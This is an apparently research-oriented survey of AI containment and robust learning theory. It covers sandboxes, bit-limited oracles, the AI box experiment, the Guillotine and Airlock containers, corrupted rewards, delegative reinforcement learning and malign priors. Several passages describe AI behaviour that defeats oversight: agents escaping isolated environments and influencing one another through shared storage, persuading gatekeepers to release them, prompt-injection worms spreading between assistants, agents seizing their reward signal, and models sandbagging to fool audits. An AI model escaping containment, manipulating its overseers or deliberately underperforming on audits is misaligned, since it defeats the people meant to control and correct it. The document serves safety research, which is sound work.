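Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any would withstand an intelligence greater than ours, and none was built to contain one. AI also needs clusters of computers and graphics processors, whose complicated drivers require deep access to the hardware. Developers in a race would probably reject heavy containment because it would slow them down, and they might switch off a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms. The researchers call containment "not a long-term solution" and want to use it to test AIs that will eventually be safe for other reasons, such as having learned what people value.

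### Limiting the answers to a few bits

The strictest container in these proposals lets the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. A question with *k* possible answers releases at most log₂ *k* bits, so 20 questions with four answers each release at most

20 × log₂ 4 = 40 bits

At eight bits per letter, that is enough for a five-letter word, which leaves no room for a persuasive speech or a hidden program.

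The user can still learn a lot, because most of the meaning is in the questions. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of answers, so a chemist with a numbered list of a trillion compounds could find out which one the AI recommends. But the AI could not describe a compound not on the list, or explain its choice.

The limit also restricts how much damage a hostile AI can do. Compare its answers with answers picked at random:

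chance of disaster with the AI's answers ≤ 4²⁰ × chance of disaster with random answers

If an AI can only answer one question with four options, a hostile AI can make disaster at most four times as likely as a random answer would, because a random answer has a one-in-four chance of matching the AI's choice. If acting on a random answer carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the AI can raise that to four in a million at most. With 20 such questions, random answers have a 1-in-4²⁰ chance of matching the AI's sequence, so the AI could multiply the risk by up to about a trillion. The bound is then of little use unless random answers are almost perfectly safe.

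All of this assumes the AI has no other way to send information. If it could choose among eight delays before each answer, the delays would carry another 60 bits. A container can prevent this by releasing answers on a fixed schedule. The limit also has to cover all sessions combined, because twenty such questions a day would add up to 14,600 bits in a year, enough for about 1,800 letters of text.

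For the bill-paying assistant, the four answers might be "pay", "ask the user", "ignore" and "report as fraud". Each answer takes two bits, so 40 bits would cover 20 bills but would be too few to send anyone the user's bank statements. But if a fraudulent email fooled the assistant, a single "pay" would be enough to lose the money.

Such limits work best when a simple program can check the AI's work, which is true of few of an assistant's tasks. If the AI has to prove a theorem, for example, a proof checker inside the container could examine the proof and release only the word "proved" or "unproved". If the checker is sound, the user can believe "proved" even if the AI is hostile.

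With longer answers, the person reading them becomes a weak point. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers Oracles, confined AIs that only answer questions, strictly safer than AIs free to act, but warns that users could fall for manipulation or come to depend on them. In a role-playing game called the AI box experiment, one person plays the AI and tries to persuade a "gatekeeper" to release it. According to the slides from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a player called Tuxedage both succeeded as the AI. A few games between volunteers are weak evidence about real gatekeepers, but a superintelligent AI should be at least as persuasive as those two players.

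### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Another approach is to remove the agent's reason to influence the outside world. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter did this for an idealised agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their boxed myopic agent sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It is myopic in that it tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode, which ends if the door is opened.

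Even if the agent could persuade the operator to go out and buy it more computers, the computers could not increase the reward it was trying to maximise, because the episode would be over by the time the operator opened the door.

However, the agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might get this wrong. If it concluded that its reward depended on events outside the room after the episode, it would have a reason to influence those events. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore make the agent favour explanations that take little memory to compute. They assume that an explanation involving the outside world takes more memory than an equally accurate one that covers only the room. If so, they prove, the agent eventually stops trying to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty on memory grows. They also prove that the agent eventually earns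 at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes to try new things so that the agent doesn't have to experiment at random.

"Eventually" could be a long time, and the theorem doesn't rule out misbehavior before then. Nobody could run the agent as defined, because it considers far too many explanations. The container also has to stay sealed for the whole episode, which rules out an assistant that sends emails as it works.

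The agent could also still mislead the operator. It earns its reward by satisfying the operator, and a convincing wrong answer may do that as well as a correct one. The design therefore suits questions whose answers the operator can check before opening the door.

### Hiding people from the agent

An agent with no knowledge of people would find it harder to manipulate them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a model is computing, to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

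Hubinger points out that a model restricted in this way might still create another model that did consider the outside world. The most capable STEM AI would probably have goals that conflicted with ours, so safety would depend on the transparency tools preventing training from producing one with such goals. A lack of information about people might make that easier but wouldn't guarantee it.

The restriction would also make the AI much less useful. It could work on protein folding or nanotechnology, and Hubinger thinks the benefits could be enormous. But it couldn't help researchers make other AIs safe for people, because that requires thinking about people. It might speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the work on controlling it. It couldn't work as an email assistant either, since that requires understanding who is writing and what they want. Current language models learn from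 vast amounts of human writing, so a developer couldn't turn one into a STEM AI just by sandboxing it.

Babcock and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which developers withhold material such as facts about the AI's researchers, books on psychology and manuals for the hardware it runs on. This conflicts with teaching the AI human values, because information about what people want is also useful for manipulating them. Experts disagree about how much an AI could infer from the remaining material. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could infer much of how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that such a mind would need a great deal of gradual observation.

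### Does computer science rule out containment?

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can guarantee containment, however good the engineering. They consider a containment program that would simulate an AI's behaviour and stop the AI if it was going to harm people. To work, the containment program would have to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether running that program would cause harm.

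Suppose such a harm checker existed. For any harmless calculation, we could write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful if the calculation finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when the calculation finishes, so the harm checker could determine whether any given calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the harm checker can't exist.

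The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give a correct answer for every program. Developers only have to verify the system they are building, and they can choose a design that is easy to verify. They can also reject any program they can't prove safe, as CaMeLoT does with an agent's plans, though this means rejecting some safe ones.

A container can limit what an agent releases without the designer having to predict what the agent will do. If a gate can pass only one of four answers, it releases at most two bits, whatever program is running behind it. An engineer would have to verify the gate and the container's walls, which are far simpler than the agent. Verification is still difficult because the hardware has to behave as the proof assumes. A proof about the gate also can't establish that acting on an answer is safe, because that depends on the world outside the container.

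### Containers designed for a hostile AI

*Guillotine* (2025), by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, proposes a hypervisor for AIs that could threaten humanity. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines. An AI might study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it, for instance by measuring how long operations take, to defeat them later. The paper proposes designing the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage so that they reveal as little as possible. If the software fails, physical fail-safes could disconnect the network cables or even flood the data centre. These would still work against an AI that had taken over every program in the building, but only if someone noticed in time.

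In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) went further and built a prototype. Airlock uses confidential computing, processor features that keep a virtual machine's memory private even from the computer's operating system. In a conventional sandbox, the host's software separates the agent from the supervisor that checks its actions, so an agent that takes over the host also controls the supervisor. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines.

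The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Every request to open a file or contact a website goes to the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the user's policy. The supervisor also holds the real passwords, as the proxy in *Tracekit Box* does. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has already taken over its own virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping it. Even then, the agent can reach only the files and addresses that the policy allows.

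Airlock also protects the record of what the agent did. A new encrypted web connection opens only after an entry describing it has gone to an outside ledger that nobody can edit. If the agent later took over the supervisor as well, it could falsify new entries but not change the old ones. For some other activity, such as opening files, it could hide only the last few seconds before the takeover.

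On the prototype, file operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. That would matter little to an assistant handling a few bills. These figures are approximate because no processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so the researchers imitated them in software on a small development board.

Airlock's guarantee holds only if the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine work correctly. The researchers added about 12,600 lines of code, not all of it in trusted components, but the supervisor's machine also contains an entire Linux kernel. The guarantee doesn't cover the misuse of approved services or some hidden channels, such as signals in the timing of operations. Airlock also confines the agent's software but not necessarily its language model, which may run on another company's servers, whereas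 the container that Babcock and colleagues had in mind would hold the AI itself.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed confining whole groups of agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues, describes "sandbox economies", in which agents trade with one another behind a barrier that separates them from the human economy. A second DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), argues that AGI might first appear as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. No single agent would then look dangerous, so the container would have to surround the market in which they trade. Market rules, audits, reputations and human oversight would govern the trades inside.

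The important choice is how permeable to make the barrier. In a sealed market, the bill-paying assistant could hire a bookkeeping agent with play money, and fraud would cost nobody anything, but the electricity bill would remain unpaid. Paying it requires letting real money through the barrier, and a false account number could get through too. It is also unclear whether market rules would stop agents from secretly cooperating. These papers offer a research programme more than a finished design, and neither shows that such a market would contain capable agents.

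### Is sandboxing enough?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation left an isolated environment. The test Schneier quotes found that ordinary virtual machines do not reliably contain agents skilled at hacking.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks whether better sandboxes would solve the problem. He presents the post mainly as an attempt to referee other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in shared storage.

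Green worries that personal assistants share far more than that, including email, chat and documents. A hostile message could act as a worm, copying itself from one assistant to the next like the experimental email prompt of 2024. Green had not seen such a worm outside research.

Even Airlock would let the worm through if the policy allowed the assistant to write to the next victim. Limits on who an assistant may write to, or how often, would slow the worm, but they would also block some legitimate mail.

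Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent more incidents like the one in July as agents become more capable. That seems right for agents that need open channels to do their work, but less clearly so for an agent that works alone and releases a few bits or a machine-checked proof. Failures of ordinary sandboxes also don't show that a purpose-built one would fail. But Abdollahi and colleagues, who measured how well Airlock works and how fast it runs, argued for its security using analysis rather than attacks by a highly capable agent.

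Turchin (2021) modelled the best possible confinement on the layered defences of nuclear power plants. Turchin considers a box a poor solution by itself, but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. A container is more likely to hold if the agent stops and reports the problem when it meets a barrier, because an agent that keeps looking for a way round will eventually test every part of the container.

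## Can a learning agent be guaranteed to do well in a hostile environment?

A sandbox can limit what an agent does, but it doesn't make the agent good at its task. Learning theorists try to prove that an agent that knows nothing about its environment at first will eventually perform nearly as well as possible. The agents in these proofs learn by trial and error, and most are far simpler than a language model with tools. But the negative results hold no matter how capable the agent is, so they show what an agent must know in advance or learn from someone it can trust.

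### Two doors

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. For the bill-paying assistant, a state might be the list of unpaid bills and the bank balance, and an action might be paying one of them.

Every learner at first gets less reward than the best policy would have, and this shortfall is called regret. Theorists say a learner has learned if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if total regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, it is about 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and the average keeps falling.

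A learning agent can't be guaranteed to do well if its environment contains a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example, adapted here to use doors. Every morning, an agent has to go through one of two doors. Behind one, it earns $1 and returns by evening. The other locks behind it, and it never earns anything again. A second building looks identical but has the doors swapped, so the agent can't find out which building it is in without risking the trap.

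Suppose the agent takes the left door on the first morning with probability *p*. Over *T* days, its expected regret is at least (1 − *p*)*T* dollars if the left door is safe and at least *pT* dollars if the right door is safe. These bounds add up to *T*, so in at least one of the buildings the agent can expect to lose at least half of what it could have earned. That is at least $500 over 1,000 days, or 50 cents a day however long it runs. A cleverer agent does no better, because the only experiment that would distinguish the buildings may be fatal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about unverifiable emails has the same form.

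Most proofs of low regret avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. The episodic proofs either return the agent to the start after each episode or stop counting the damage from earlier ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this episodic sense, across a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. This is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery or in managing someone's bank account. An adversary can also build new traps and make them look worth trying.

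### Planning for the worst case

A more modest aim is to choose the policy with the best guarantee. The designer lists the environments that the agent might be in, works out each policy's expected reward in the least favourable one, and picks the policy for which that figure is highest:

max over policies π of min over environments e of V(π, e)

For the two buildings, this rule recommends tossing a coin, which guarantees only an expected $500 over 1,000 days. The rule is more useful when some action has a tolerable worst case.

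In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set *U*(s, a) of possible probabilities for what follows action *a* in state *s*. The value of a state, *V*(s), then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(next state) under P) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, determines how much later rewards count. The equation is like a game in which the agent moves first and an opponent then picks the worst probabilities the set allows.

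Suppose the assistant earns 1 for a bill it pays at once and 0.8 for a bill it pays after phoning the supplier, which takes time. Paying at once carries a risk *p* that a fraudster empties the account, and then all later rewards are zero. The assistant knows only that *p* is between 0 and 5%. Phoning removes the risk. With γ at 0.9, the value of having a working account is

V = max { 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, 0.8 + 0.9 × V }

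Phoning every time is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. When V is 8, paying at once is worth 7.84 at worst, so the assistant phones. An agent convinced that the risk was 1% would always pay at once and expect about 9.2, but if the true risk were 5%, it would get 6.9 on average.

The example also shows why such agents are usually criticized as too cautious. If there are no fraudsters, the robust assistant still phones every supplier and gets 8 when it could have had 10. The equation increases this caution by letting the opponent choose new probabilities at every step. That suits an adversary who adapts, but it exaggerates the danger from probabilities that are unknown but fixed.

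### What infra-Bayesianism adds

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses about its environment and updates them as evidence arrives. The strongest guarantees for such agents require the list to include the true hypothesis. But the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so no list the agent could work with includes a full description of that world. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that a Bayesian agent can then become confidently wrong.

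Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For the assistant, a hypothesis might be that the payment gateway pays only listed accounts, while emails may contain anything. The assistant could learn this without modeling fraudsters. The agent plans for the worst distribution in a set and assigns no probabilities to the set's members. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The agent can still use ordinary probabilities to weigh one set against another.

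Robust decision processes also use sets, but infra-Bayesianism adds a rule for learning from evidence without abandoning a good plan. A well-known puzzle shows why the agent needs this rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent has to guess whether it is red or black, and wins $1 if it is right.

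Before the draw, a plan to guess black wins on 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mix, because yellow and black both win. A plan to guess red is guaranteed to win on only 30, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to guess black, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it now disregards the yellow case and considers the worst case again, it switches to red, because there may be no black balls. An opponent who can predict this switch can exploit it.

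The infra-Bayesian agent keeps an account of what it would have won in the cases that the evidence has ruled out. In this theory, each member of a set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*, and gives a plan with payoff *f* the value

λ × (average of f under μ) + b

When evidence rules something out, the update removes that part of μ and adds its payoff to *b*. If *y* of the balls are yellow, guessing black is then worth (60 − *y*)/90 + *y*/90, which is always 60/90. Guessing red is worth 30/90 + *y*/90, which may be as low as 30/90, so the agent stays with black, as planned.

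Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of conventional learners. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on what it predicts the agent will choose. An adversary who studies an agent before attacking is a little like that predictor, because the adversary's behaviour depends on the agent's policy as well as its past actions. But the program handles only problems whose state doesn't change, which therefore can't contain traps and are much simpler than the tasks of an assistant with access to a mailbox.

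Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, partly answer the objection that such an agent would be too cautious. Their agent starts with many hypotheses, and for each one there is an average reward it can guarantee if that hypothesis is true. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis must do about as well as the highest reward guaranteed under any true one. Suppose that under one hypothesis up to 5% of payments are fraudulent, and under another up to 1% are. If both are true, the agent's average reward must approach what is guaranteed under the 1% hypothesis. The agent stays cautious only about possibilities that no true hypothesis rules out.

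They prove that total regret over *T* episodes grows no faster than about √*T*, whereas the best earlier bound was *T* to the power 2/3. Halving the average regret per episode thus takes about four times as many episodes instead of eight. The new bound is better only when *T* is large, because it grows faster with the number of states, and the algorithm isn't efficient enough to run on large problems. The proof for decision processes also relies on episodes that start afresh, but an assistant that loses all its user's money in one episode doesn't get it back for the next.

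### Rewards that someone can falsify

The agents so far could at least rely on their rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dropped that assumption. In their model, every state has a true reward, which is what the designers care about, and an observed reward, which is what the agent receives:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

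The function C_s leaves rewards unchanged in ordinary states, but in a corrupt state it can turn any reward into any other. Examples of corrupt rewards include a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles hitting the same targets for points, and an imaginary house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Neither example involves an adversary, but an adversary can corrupt rewards deliberately. If the bill-paying assistant learned from thank-you messages, a fraudster could reward it by sending them.

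Everitt and colleagues first prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with its mirror image. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. In the mirror image, each state's true reward is 1 minus what it was, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before. The agent therefore behaves in the same way in both. If it earns a true total of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror image. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any agent could earn in the original, which makes *t* − *m* the highest total in the mirror image. The two regrets then add up to

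(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m

One of them must be at least half of *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst possible agent. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes, but for all it can tell, the reward for cakes is the false one.

### Why good intentions are not enough

One suggestion is that the agent should treat observed reward as evidence and maximise the true reward it infers. Everitt and colleagues tested this idea in deliberately easy conditions. Only a few states are corrupt, and the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. Good states are also common: at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

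Even so, in some environments this agent's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this limit is 0.99, close to the worst possible. An agent that maximizes observed reward does equally badly.

After exploring every state, the well-meaning agent settles in the one that looks best given its evidence. But there is another environment that would always give the agent the same evidence, and in which the state it chose is really worth only 0.01 and the state that looked worst is worth 1. Only those two states need to be corrupt. The theorem requires the agent's initial beliefs to eventually single out one favourite state, as almost all initial beliefs do.

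### Comparing one source with another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only when it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can also observe a state's reward from other states. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each one from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote, because at most *q* of the observations can be wrong and all the correct ones agree. With one corrupt state, for example, three observing states are enough. When the agent can learn the true rewards in either way, the average regret of the well-meaning agent falls to zero.

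The paper compares four ways of teaching an agent what is valuable:

| Source of the agent's values | Where it can learn about a state | Can it cross-check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only in that state | No |
| Watching what a person does | Mostly in nearby states | Not always |
| Stories about how people behave | Almost anywhere | Yes, if few places are corrupt |
| Careful evaluations by a supervisor | Somewhere safe, such as the laboratory | Yes |

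The assistant could confirm that a payment reached the right place in any of three ways: checking the bank's records, phoning the electricity company, or looking at the user's account page. If at most one of these sources is false, the majority is right, but an adversary who controls two of them can outvote the third. Ten emails from the same forger should count as one source.

The proof shows that learning takes a finite time, but its upper limit on that time is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps even with only 100 states, four actions and at most ten steps between any two states. A better explorer would presumably be much faster. The more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes there are no traps, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

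### Choosing at random among the good options

Where an agent can't compare sources, Everitt and colleagues suggest making it a quantilising agent, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. Such an agent picks at random from all the options that look good enough instead of choosing the one that looks best. An attacker can easily make one false option look best, but it is harder to make most of the good-looking options false.

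In the easy conditions described above, with at most *q* corrupt states out of *n*, the paper sets the threshold for "good enough" at 1 − √(*q*/*n*) and proves that

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If one state in 100 is corrupt, √(1/100) is 0.1, so the agent considers every state whose observed reward is at least 0.9. The proof allows for ten states meeting that threshold, one of which is corrupt and has a true reward of 0. The agent then picks an uncorrupted state with probability 0.9 and earns at least 0.9 there, so its average reward is at least 0.81 and its regret is at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With two corrupt states in 100, its regret is at most 0.26, while both other agents can have a regret of 0.99.

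The agent has to choose among outcomes, not actions. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state and one leads to a good state. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action but sometimes picks one at random will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the good one. Likewise, an assistant should count 99 links to one fraudulent website as a single option.

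In a shorter conference paper with the same title, Everitt and colleagues tested agents on a grid of 25 squares. The good squares had a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt square appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Over 100 runs, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, received an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.009. Quantilising agents averaged a true reward of 0.67–0.77, depending on the threshold, but their results varied very widely between runs. These averages and spreads are almost exactly what would result if the agent settled permanently on the corrupt square in 15–26% of runs and on a good square in the rest.

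So a quantilising agent can still fail completely, only less often. That may be acceptable for one of many small payments but not for a user's life savings. The guarantee also weakens quickly as corruption spreads. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the limit on regret is already 0.75, and fake invoices are easy to produce. Like the cross-checking agent, the quantilising agent also begins by visiting every state at least once, which would be disastrous if one were a trap.

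### Asking an advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or let an advisor, such as a human expert, act in its place. When the advisor acts, the agent observes both the action and the result.

The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability, ε. It can otherwise be quite bad at the job. An advisor that took the best action one time in ten and wasted the other nine would qualify, as long as the wasted actions did no lasting harm.

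The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent then does the following:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, and the agent takes it.
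3. If even one hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities, drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely, and after a fixed time picks again.

In the two-door example, the agent delegates on the first morning. A sane advisor takes the safe door, and the agent learns from this which building it is in, so it never has to delegate again.

If the agent plans over about *H* rounds, its total regret grows like *H* to the power 3/4 and the number of delegations like *H* to the power 1/4. Leaving out constants, 10,000 rounds would give a regret of about 1,000 and ten delegations. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε at one in ten, the bound doesn't rule out any possible regret until the agent plans over roughly 90 million rounds, even if the remaining constants are set to 1. The theorem shows that an agent can both avoid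 traps and learn to act well, which earlier regret bounds had not shown, but not that this is practical. It covers only finite lists of states, actions and hypotheses.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier version, also covers corrupt states, where neither the rewards nor the advisor is reliable. The proof treats every corrupt state as a trap with zero reward, so the agent learns to stay out. This works only if the advisor's actions never lead from an honest state to a corrupt one and a good action that avoids corruption is always available.

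Kosoy calls these requirements unrealistic for human beings. They also exclude the most important use of such an agent, preventing catastrophes that people can't avoid by themselves. The bill-paying assistant's natural advisor is the user, whom an attacker can deceive, as Anthropic's phishing exercise showed. An agent with a deceived advisor would delegate correctly, watch the advisor take the wrong action and conclude that the action was safe.

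In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen suggested that the result may apply only to environments in which every state can be reached from every other, which would exclude traps. He pointed to a step in the proof that discards unreachable states, but that step removes only states that the agent can't reach from its starting point. An agent can reach a trap but can't usefully leave it, so the locked room behind the second door would remain, and the objection doesn't seem to succeed.

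One broader objection, which critics have raised in online discussions with Kosoy, is that a powerful AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, so the real danger is an AI that does so deliberately. Kosoy replies that many deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance. For example, an agent that takes over its own reward signal doesn't know which rewards are corrupt, and it would leave the signal alone if an advisor had taught it this.

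Another doubt is that the advisor may fail to recognise harmful plans, such as building a harmless-looking gadget that is really a self-copying machine. Kosoy replies that a careful advisor doesn't do complicated things without understanding them, so the agent may not do them either. The advisor could keep a diary of reasons for complicated plans, and the agent would have to write reasons that the advisor would find convincing. Kosoy concedes that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could give every argument for a plan and none against it.

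Critics have also asked whether any of this is safer than having a person review everything the agent does. Kosoy more or less accepts the comparison for the present theory, where the gain is that the person has to review much less. A later proposal of Kosoy's relaxes the demand for a perfect advisor by borrowing from quantilisation. Suppose the advisor has a 1% chance of entering a trap in the next hour. The agent samples five things that the advisor might do in that hour and carries out the one it rates highest. Even if it always mistakes a trap for the best option, the risk is at most 5%, because it can enter a trap only if at least one of the five is a trap. An agent that searched freely for the best-looking plan would have no such limit.

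### An attack through the agent's own reasoning

All these agents depend on a prior, the probability an agent gives each hypothesis before it has any evidence. A general agent needs a very broad prior. The broadest one commonly used in theory is the universal prior, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what the agent will observe. It gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2 to the power −*L*, so shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, count for more.

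Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be malign. Some short programs describe a whole universe with simple laws, and in some of those universes intelligent beings would evolve. A program could consist of such a universe plus a rule for reading predictions off some conspicuous part of it. If the beings worked out that agents elsewhere reason with a universal prior, they could deliberately place predictions in that part. They would predict correctly until they gained the agent's confidence. Then, at an important decision, they would make a false prediction that led the agent to do what they wanted.

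The honest explanation of the agent's observations should win unless it is longer. Christiano's reason for thinking that it might be longer is that it has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out this particular agent's sensors from everything else in the universe, which may take many bits. The beings can choose a place that is easy to describe, and they can concentrate on agents whose decisions matter. Suppose this makes the hostile program 30 bits shorter. (Nobody knows the real lengths.) Before any evidence arrives, it has 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as much weight. As long as both programs predict equally well, evidence changes nothing:

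odds after the evidence = 2³⁰ × (1 / 1) = 2³⁰

No hostile message has to reach the agent for this to happen, so neither a sandbox nor a filter would stop it.

A direct remedy would be to remove the hostile hypotheses from the prior. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests a field called metacosmology, which would study what kinds of minds arise under simple physical laws, what they want and what resources they have. Designers might use it to build an "atheist prior", which excludes hypotheses in which someone is simulating the agent's world. Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The knowledge could also be dangerous, because people who understood what potential simulators wanted would be easier to blackmail, and would have to commit in advance to refusing the blackmailers' demands.

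Penalising programs that use a lot of computation or memory would disfavour hypotheses that have to simulate a universe. The boxed myopic agent's preference for explanations that need little memory is one such penalty, though it has a different purpose.

Kosoy also sees delegation as a defence. When a disastrous action finally looks best under the hostile hypothesis but unsafe under the honest one, the agent delegates to its advisor. It loses confidence in the hostile hypothesis when the advisor does something else. But this works only if the agent is still considering the honest hypothesis. Kosoy's algorithm drops hypotheses that become too unlikely, and it would immediately drop one that started out a billion times less likely than its rival. The 2019 theorem avoids this by giving every hypothesis on a finite list the same initial weight, which is impossible for the set of all possible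 programs.

The main objection to Christiano's argument is that nobody will build an agent with a universal prior. No computer can calculate it, and today's models learn by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, without any explicit list of hypotheses. Kosoy replies that any capable general learner has to favour simple explanations and consider a very wide range of them, so it will behave somewhat as if it had such a prior, even if the prior isn't explicit. One critic doubts that the resemblance will be close. Another has argued that adjusting a list of probabilities leaves no room for anything with aims of its own. Kosoy answers that the aims would be inside the hypotheses.

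A stronger objection to the argument, at least for now, is that an agent with limited computing power can't simulate a universe until a civilisation appears in it. A very intelligent agent might be able to work out what such beings would want without simulating them, so Kosoy ties the size of the risk to how much a superintelligent AI knows about metacosmology. Beings in different universes might also want different things from the agent, in which case their influence might largely cancel out. The case for malign priors rests entirely on reasoning of this kind, and no experiment has produced the effect. Malicious emails are a far greater danger to current assistants.

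## Can a trustworthy agent be built from parts that can be fooled?

Nobody can read everything an agent does, so developers use other AI models to help train and check it. A reward model, for example, scores the agent's answers in place of a person. Attackers can fool these models, as they can any other, and an agent may learn to fool them during training.

### An agent that learns to fool its teacher

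FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that most proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on such helpers. Suppose a reward model scores the bill-paying assistant's summaries during training. If it overrates confident summaries, the assistant will learn to write confident ones, whether or not they are true, even if it has no bad intentions. Reward models already give high scores to some gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original.

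FAR.AI's researchers rated five methods by their own judgement:

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debates between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
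| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A model that imitates people gains little by cheating, but it can't become much more capable than they are. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. Copies of the model work together on harder questions, and developers then train a new model to match the group. The copies have reason to avoid confusing one another, but one bad answer could still spread through the group.

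Auditing tools might be fooled too, though they look safer because the system isn't rewarded for fooling them. A developer whose expensive model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt might produce a model that passes without being safe. Later evidence suggests that audits are easy to fool. FAR.AI's research list, *All Publications*, includes a December 2025 experiment on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Tests of the models' answers and simple tests of their internal workings could not consistently distinguish sandbagging from honest failure. Further training reliably restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it also improved some honest models, which could then be mistaken for sandbaggers.

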